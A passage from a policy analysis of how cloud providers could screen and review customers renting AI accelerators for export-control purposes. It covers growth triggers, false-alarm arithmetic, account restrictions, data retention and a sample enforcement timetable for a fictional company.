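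The guidance also treats it as a warning sign if the seller can't find out where the customer's headquarters or ultimate parent is, or if the customer refuses to disclose it. The same applies if the customer itself rents out computing and cannot affirm that its users are not headquartered in China. A cloud provider could adapt this for resellers, whose use may jump because of a new customer the provider has never heard of.

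A jump in accelerator use and an unanswered question about the customer are much stronger evidence together than either is alone. Growth is common, and so are incomplete files on old accounts, but a company that wants ten times as many accelerators and won't name its parent gives the provider a clear reason to pause and investigate. The guidance advises sellers to ask about ownership, line of business and intended use.

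### Whether software can tell what the chips are doing

A provider would get fewer useless alerts if it could distinguish a jump caused by training a large model from one caused by a busy website. Researchers have had some success telling the two apart using data such as chip and memory activity. Heim and colleagues cited an accuracy of 95 percent.

Software that classifies customers with 95 percent accuracy can still be wrong about half of those it reports as training large models. Suppose 500 of a provider's 10,000 largest accelerator customers are training large models, and the software classifies 95 percent of each group correctly. It finds 475 of the 500 but also wrongly labels 475 of the other 9,500. The real error rate would probably be higher, because commercial customers run mixed workloads and the software would have to classify kinds of model developed after it was built.

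A customer with something to hide could disguise its accelerator use, perhaps making it less efficient. Even perfect classification would show only that a customer was training a model, which is legal for nearly everyone who does it. The software could help decide which questions to ask first, but it would be a weak basis for accusing a customer of lying about its purpose.

### The false-alarm problem

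The rarity of dangerous accounts is a bigger problem than imperfect software, because even a fairly accurate trigger can flag mostly harmless accounts. Suppose a provider has a million accounts and 50 are of concern, for example because a hidden owner in an arms-embargoed country controls them. If a trigger flags 80 percent of those 50 and 1 percent of the others, it flags 40 accounts of concern and about 10,000 harmless ones. Only one flagged account in 251 is then of concern.

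In general, if *p* is the share of accounts that are of concern, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

share of flagged accounts that are of concern = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

With *p* at 0.00005, nearly all flagged accounts are harmless, even though the trigger correctly leaves 99 percent of harmless accounts unflagged. Raising detection from 80 to 100 percent would add ten accounts to the 40 correctly flagged. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent would reduce the number of harmless accounts flagged by about 9,000.

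The easiest way to cut false alarms is to stop screening accounts that could hardly matter. The table below applies the same trigger to only the provider's 10,000 largest accelerator customers, again at $1,180 per full review. Nobody knows how many of the 50 would be in that group, so the table shows three possibilities.

| Accounts screened | Of concern among them | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right | Cost of full reviews |
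|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All million | 50 | 40 | 10,000 | 0.4% | $11.8 million |
| Largest 10,000 | 50 | 40 | 100 | 29% | $165,000 |
| Largest 10,000 | 30 | 24 | 100 | 19% | $146,000 |
| Largest 10,000 | 10 | 8 | 100 | 7% | $127,000 |

Most accounts of concern for export control and AI oversight should be in the large group, because a customer who rents a handful of chips can do little that either is meant to prevent. Screening everyone would cost the provider $296,000 for each account of concern it flags. In the middle case it pays about $6,100, but it misses 26 of the 50, including all 20 of the small ones. If the government mainly wants to find hackers, the savings don't justify the misses, since hackers rent few chips and could all be among the accounts nobody screened.

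The 1 percent false-alarm rate may be too low an estimate for large customers. They often start and finish big projects, so a growth trigger might wrongly flag 10 percent of them. In the middle case, the provider would then have about 1,000 harmless accounts to review alongside the 24, at a cost of $1.2 million. That is affordable, but reviewers who find nothing wrong in 97 or 98 cases out of a hundred may stop looking carefully.

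How often the provider applies the test also matters. If a monthly test has a 1 percent false-alarm rate and results are independent, 11 percent of harmless customers will set it off at least once in a year. With a daily test, 97 percent will. A vendor's claim of "1 percent false alarms" therefore means little unless it states the time period it covers.

A short first check can reduce the work. Suppose staff spend 20 minutes, or $39, on each flagged account, and this clears 90 percent of the harmless accounts but also 10 percent of those of concern. Across all million accounts, the check lowers the total cost from $11.8 million to about $1.6 million but misses four of the 40 accounts of concern. Across the largest 10,000, it saves only about $100,000 and misses two or three of the 24, so full reviews seem worth the money there.

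The 80 percent detection rate is the least reliable number because it holds only if most accounts of concern show a jump. If a foreign group buys a company that uses 5,000 accelerators and keeps using 5,000, it will never set off the alarm, however good the software. For such customers, the provider still has to rely on reports of ownership changes and the yearly review.

### A workable trigger

A provider could ignore changes that leave a customer below about 1,000,000 TPP, or 64 H100s. Between 1,000,000 and 12,000,000 TPP, it could review a customer whose use reaches four times the level at its last review. Above 12,000,000 TPP, doubling could be enough to trigger a review because the amounts are much larger. The provider would apply the test when the customer asks for chips, and again to actual use, since a customer with unused quota could increase its use without asking.

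Under this rule, an increase from 8 H100s to 64 would trigger a review, but an increase from 700 to 800 would not. The provider would not contact the student with 8 GPUs. Fernhill's request for 800 would trigger a review before it received the chips, and the provider would ask who owned the company. An overseas operator would keep a separate running total for customers from listed countries, and would include customers whose parent company was unknown until they said who owned them.

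These levels are a judgment, and a provider could improve on them with its own data. Before adopting a rule, it can use its billing records to work out how many alarms the rule would have raised last year. If a fourfold rise would have flagged half of its large customers, the ratio is too low for that provider. It is harder to test how many dangerous accounts the rule would have caught, because few providers will have enough confirmed cases.

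The review can be short for most growing customers. If 2,000 of the 10,000 largest customers triggered a review each year, confirming their owners at $39 each would cost $78,000. Full reviews of all 2,000 would cost $2.4 million, so the provider might reserve full reviews for customers whose answers are missing or don't fit the size of the order.

### Use spread over several accounts or providers

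All these triggers depend on the provider seeing a customer's total use, which it may not. A company may have separate accounts for its research team, its products and a subsidiary, often for ordinary accounting reasons. A provider's staff can link accounts on its own service that share a company number, an ultimate parent, a payment method or an administrator, and apply the trigger to their combined use.

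When a customer uses several providers, none of them knows the customer's total. A company with 400 H100s at each of two providers has 12.7 million TPP, but each provider sees only about 6.3 million. Many companies split their use legitimately, to get better prices or to keep working if one provider fails. Splitting is less convenient for a single large training run, because chips in different places exchange data more slowly, but it barely hinders running a finished model or doing many smaller jobs.

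Providers could ask their largest customers how much computing they rent elsewhere, though a customer that splits its use to avoid a review would not answer honestly. A government could collect figures from all the providers and add them up. The providers would then have to identify customers in the same way, preferably by the ultimate parent's company number, and give the government commercially sensitive information about many companies that have done nothing wrong. Limiting the reports to customers above 1,000,000 TPP at any one provider would spare most companies, but it would miss anyone who rented less than that from each of a dozen providers.

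## What should happen to a running account when a review is due or fails?

If a provider refuses a new customer, the customer loses nothing it was already using and can try another provider the same day. An existing customer may have its website, its own customers' records and a half-trained model on the provider's machines. If the provider cuts off the account, the website and the training stop at once, and the customer can't move to another provider because it can't reach its data.

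Two incidents at Google Cloud suggest how much damage a shutdown can do, although neither involved an identity check. In May 2024 the Australian pension fund UniSuper, which has more than 600,000 members, lost its private cloud environment. According to iTnews' *UniSuper's Google cloud deletion traced to "blank parameter" in setup*, a setting left blank had given the environment a one-year expiry date. UniSuper's online services were down for nine days and had to be rebuilt from backups. TechSpot dates the full recovery to 15 May, 13 days after the outage began. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024) credits a backup at another company with saving the fund's data.

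On 19 May 2026 an automated action by Google wrongly suspended many accounts, including that of Railway, a company that runs other companies' software. According to *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026), Google contacted nobody beforehand. Railway got its account back ten minutes after finding the cause, but its disks, servers and network had to be recovered separately, and the outage lasted about eight hours. Even software on Railway's own machines and on Amazon's went offline, because the system that directed traffic to it ran on Google's cloud. Railway accepted responsibility for that design. InfoQ (2026) reported that one of Railway's customers made an emergency move to Microsoft's cloud.

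A quick appeal is therefore not enough to protect a customer. The provider has to catch its mistakes before it turns anything off.

### What the 2024 proposal and EU law require

Section 7.302(d)(3) of the 2024 proposal from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would have each provider write its own procedures for customers it can't identify. These would cover when to refuse an account, how a customer may use an account while verification is pending, when to close the account after verification fails, and what redress to offer. BIS suggests restricting the account's permissions or monitoring it more closely while verification is pending. A provider could keep an account open under extra monitoring after verification has failed.

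This flexibility suits running accounts but guarantees customers very little. BIS sets no minimum notice period or deadline for the provider's decision, and gives customers no right to retrieve their data. The provider must offer some form of redress, but the same employee who closed the account could hear the appeal.

BIS was stricter about foreign resellers. A provider that knew a reseller had not fixed the problems with its identification program would have to end the relationship within 30 calendar days. That could cut off all the reseller's customers, including those who had passed every check, and BIS proposed no arrangements for them.

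EU law gives banks less choice. Under Article 21 of the anti-money-laundering regulation that applies from July 2027, a bank that can't complete its customer checks must end the relationship, not just monitor it more closely, and consider reporting the customer to the authorities. However, if the bank has a duty to protect the customer's assets, ending the relationship does not require it to dispose of them. A cloud rule could similarly require a provider to stop the computing without requiring it to delete the customer's files.

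The EU rule is too abrupt to copy in full. A bank can usually return a customer's balance in one payment, and the customer can use the money just as well at another bank. But software built around one cloud provider's databases may take months to move.

India already has a cloud rule that applies to existing customers. Its computer emergency response team, CERT-In, issued directions in April 2022 requiring cloud providers to validate customers' identities. According to AWS's *Manage accounts in India*, Amazon's cloud business must do this before giving a customer "new or continued access". A customer who later edits the name, address or document used for the check may have to verify again.

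### What large providers do now

Under its customer agreement of June 2026, AWS can suspend a customer immediately upon notice if it reasonably determines that the customer's use could be fraudulent or could expose AWS to liability, or that the customer is in material breach. If the customer has not fixed the problem after 30 days, AWS can end the contract. Customers who leave by choice get 30 days to retrieve their data, provided they have paid their bills. Customers whom AWS terminates for cause do not have this right, and they could include a company that failed an identity check.

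The Google Cloud terms from spring 2026 give a customer 24 hours to correct a violation of the acceptable-use policy. Google can suspend at once if it reasonably believes the law requires that. Refusing to answer a question about ownership would probably count as an ordinary breach of contract, which the customer had 30 days after written notice to correct. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes in companies' terms, found that a September revision lets Google terminate immediately if it reasonably determines that a customer's breach can't be corrected.

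The same Google terms require each party to report a change of control within 30 days, including one made through a share purchase. At least one large provider therefore already has the contract clause needed for an ownership review.

When Google suspends a project, it shuts down the software and the owner loses access. After nine months, Google marks the project for deletion and deletes it about 30 days later, though it deletes some stored files much sooner, according to Google Cloud's suspension guidelines. Customers have to appeal to get their data out, and Google says it answers most appeals within two business days. In *Suspended Google Cloud Project*, fernandoredondo (2026), a developer whose project Google had suspended over a suspected stolen key, reported still having no answer after nine days, with about 1,200 paying users locked out.

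Providers also have milder tools. Google Cloud lets its resellers block a customer from creating new virtual machines while the existing ones keep running. Microsoft's *Azure subscription states* describes a "disabled" state in which virtual machines stop but storage stays readable. After a customer cancels, Microsoft waits 30 to 90 days before permanently deleting the data, according to its *Cancel and delete your Azure subscription*. A provider could build most of a graduated response from functions like these.

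### Matching the restriction to the evidence

A restriction is worth imposing if the harm it can be expected to prevent is greater than the harm it can be expected to do. Let *q* be the chance that the customer is of concern. Let *r* be the harm the restriction would prevent if the customer is dangerous, divided by the loss it would cause if the customer is harmless. The provider should then act when

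q > 1 / (1 + r)

Refusing to supply more accelerators does little harm to a harmless customer. If *r* is 20 for this step, the provider should refuse once *q* passes about 5 percent. Taking away accelerators the customer already uses does more harm. If *r* is 10 for that step, the provider should take them away only once *q* passes 9 percent.

A trigger event alone may not provide that much evidence. In one earlier example, a growth trigger flagged 24 accounts of concern and about 1,000 harmless ones. The table assumes that 70 percent of harmless customers answer the provider's questions within two weeks and 90 percent within four, while customers of concern mostly do not answer.

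| Time since the notice | Harmless customers yet to answer | Customers of concern yet to answer | Chance that a silent customer is of concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 24 | 2% |
| Two weeks | 300 | 22 | 7% |
| Four weeks | 100 | 19 | 16% |

On these numbers, the provider should refuse more accelerators after two weeks and start taking them away after four. But this result depends on dangerous customers staying silent. If 80 percent of them answered with a convincing lie, only about 5 percent of the customers still silent after four weeks would be of concern. The provider would then mostly be punishing disorganized companies, and would do better to focus on checking the answers it had received.

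A provider can also infer less from a customer's silence if the customer never saw the message. In *Suspended AWS Account*, a customer reported in 2026 that the request for documents had gone to a spam folder. In *Suspended AWS account, root email broken because Route 53 domain stopped resolving*, another customer reported that it had registered the domain for its main email address through AWS, and the suspension took that domain offline. AWS would send the upload link only to that address, and the message bounced. These are individual complaints, but a provider can easily prevent both problems by contacting a second person and leaving the customer's email and domain running.

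The first notice should list what the provider needs and the date of each later step. If the customer hasn't answered by the reminder, an employee should phone them. Limited access should remove most accelerators but leave ordinary servers alone, since servers that run things like a web shop's checkout page are of little use for training AI. Suspension stops the servers too but leaves the data readable.

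After an account is closed, the time a customer needs to retrieve its data depends on how much data it has. Even at full speed, copying a petabyte (a million gigabytes) takes about nine days over a 10-gigabit connection and 93 days over a 1-gigabit one. Thirty days is enough for most customers, but some companies that train models need longer.

The deadline should stop running when the customer responds. The customer in *Suspended AWS Account* had uploaded the documents and was still suspended. Customers should keep their current level of access while the provider reviews the documents, even if that takes three weeks.

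### When to skip steps

A provider should act at once if someone is using the account for an attack, if a thief appears to have taken it over, or if the law forbids further service. Strong evidence of forged documents can also justify limiting access immediately, but an expired passport or an unanswered email does not.

Even in an emergency, the provider can often suspend only part of an account. Suppose a Chinese group turns out to own a customer with 800 H100s in a Malaysian data center, and the operator has no license under the 2026 remote-access rule. If the operator serves no other customers from the listed countries, taking away 43 chips would bring it below the threshold of 12,000,000 TPP. It could then finish the review at a normal pace. But if an account is stolen, the provider should block all logins until it reaches the real owner, because the thief may delete or copy the data.

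### Closures and redress

Firms can close many accounts when they become more cautious. British banks closed about 343,000 accounts in 2021–22, up from about 45,000 in 2016–17, according to the Financial Conduct Authority. In 2024 the House of Commons Treasury Committee published data showing that eight banks had closed more than 140,000 business accounts in a year, or 2.7 percent of the total. Neither figure shows how many closures were mistakes, and many of the businesses had probably stopped trading or broken the rules.

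The government responded by requiring banks to give 90 days' notice and written reasons before closing an account, except in cases such as suspected serious crime. But the rule covers only contracts made from 28 April 2026, so long-standing customers have less protection than new ones.

In 2018, a customer complained that Google had shut down a project and given three business days to resolve the problem before deletion. Tech Monitor reported that the customer asked what would have happened if the card holder had been on leave. Google then promised to stop automatic fraud suspensions for established customers who pay offline and to delay them for established online customers, 9to5Google reported. Railway's suspension eight years later was also automatic. Google has not explained it publicly, so it is unclear whether the 2018 promise should have applied.

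A cloud rule could require a named employee to approve any step that shuts down running software, and a different employee to hear appeals within two business days. Under the AWS agreement, neither side is liable for the other's lost profits, and a suspended customer still owes the fees it incurs. The rule could also make providers pay a modest fixed amount for each day of wrongful suspension, which would give them a reason to check before suspending an account.

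### Stored documents and fake requests

Every review adds personal data to the provider's files. The two-year retention period in the BIS proposal is a minimum, and BIS set no deadline for deleting the records. The EU's new regulation requires banks to keep records for five years after the customer relationship ends and then generally delete them. EU data-protection law also prohibits companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it.

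If a provider reviews an owner every year for ten years and saves every scan, it will have ten passport images where one or none would do. The BIS draft lets the provider keep "a copy or description" of a document, so it could record what it checked and delete the image. Similarly, the Indian cloud provider E2E Networks does not store a customer's full 12-digit national identity number, only enough data to prove that the check succeeded. But an investigator can't re-examine a deleted image, so a provider might keep images only where it had doubts.

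In 2025, the chat service Discord said that hackers might have obtained identity photos of about 70,000 users through a company that handled its customer support. Users had sent in documents to appeal decisions about their age, which shows that an appeals process can itself create a store of valuable documents.

Criminals bribed overseas support staff at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, for data on about 69,000 customers, including images of identity documents. They used it to pose as Coinbase and trick customers into handing over money. The company estimated the cost at $180 million to $400 million, or roughly $2,600 to $5,800 per customer. A cloud provider would probably lose less because it does not hold its customers' money, but even the lower figure is more than twice the $1,180 assumed for a full review.

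BIS would have providers limit access to the records to employees who need them, and protect the records by encryption or other methods. Those measures would not have stopped the Coinbase thefts if the bribed staff needed the records for their work. It would help more to limit how many files an employee can open in a day and raise an alarm when someone tries to exceed the limit.

Criminals can exploit re-verification without a breach by sending customers fake requests. In 2024, the Reserve Bank of India warned about fraudsters who call or message bank customers and threaten to block their accounts unless they urgently update their KYC details. A criminal posing as a cloud provider could use a similar notice to obtain an administrator's passport and password, and then take control of hundreds of accelerators.

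Genuine notices should therefore differ as much as possible from fake ones. The provider can send an email without a link, asking the customer to log in as usual to find the request. It can also publish its timetable, so customers know that it never closes an account within 24 hours over a missing document. Sending the upload link only to the main address, as AWS reportedly did, hinders impostors but also anyone who has lost access to that mailbox. A backup contact that the customer registers before any dispute would help with both problems.

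### A timetable for Fernhill

Suppose Fernhill's sale closed on 15 April 2026 and its contract required notice within 30 days, but Fernhill told nobody. In early June it used old, unused quota to expand from 8 GPUs to 800, and on 15 June the provider learned of the sale from a news report. The provider schedules every step that restricts Fernhill for a Monday, so that staff on both sides are at work if something breaks.

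| Date in 2026 | Who acts | What happens if Fernhill has not answered | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 June | Provider's review team | Asks for an ownership chart and proof of who controls the new parent; gives all the dates below | Everything, including 800 GPUs |
| 22 June | Account manager | Phones Fernhill's administrator and a second contact | Everything, including 800 GPUs |
| 29 June | Review team | Blocks new accelerators | Up to 800 GPUs; ordinary servers without limit |
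| 13 July | Head of compliance | Approves limited access, after 48 hours' warning so that Fernhill can save its work | 8 GPUs, ordinary servers and storage |
| 10 August | Head of compliance, after a colleague has heard any appeal | Suspends the account | No computing; Fernhill can read and download its data |
| 14 September | Provider's legal team | Ends the contract | Download only |
| 14 December | Provider's data team | Deletes the data, unless a court or investigator needs it | None |

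If Fernhill answered on 6 July and the owners passed the checks, the provider would lift the block on new accelerators and would not take the other steps. If Fernhill sent an incomplete chart, the provider would pause the timetable while reading it, ask for the missing part and set a new date. Fernhill could not restart the full timetable by sending the chart one page at a time.

Before limited access begins, Fernhill can use 800 GPUs for another 28 days. This amounts to 537,600 GPU-hours, which is $1.34 million of computing and 31 percent of a 90-day training run. A provider that found this too risky could move the 13 July step to 29 June, which would halve the amount but leave more honest customers without their accelerators.
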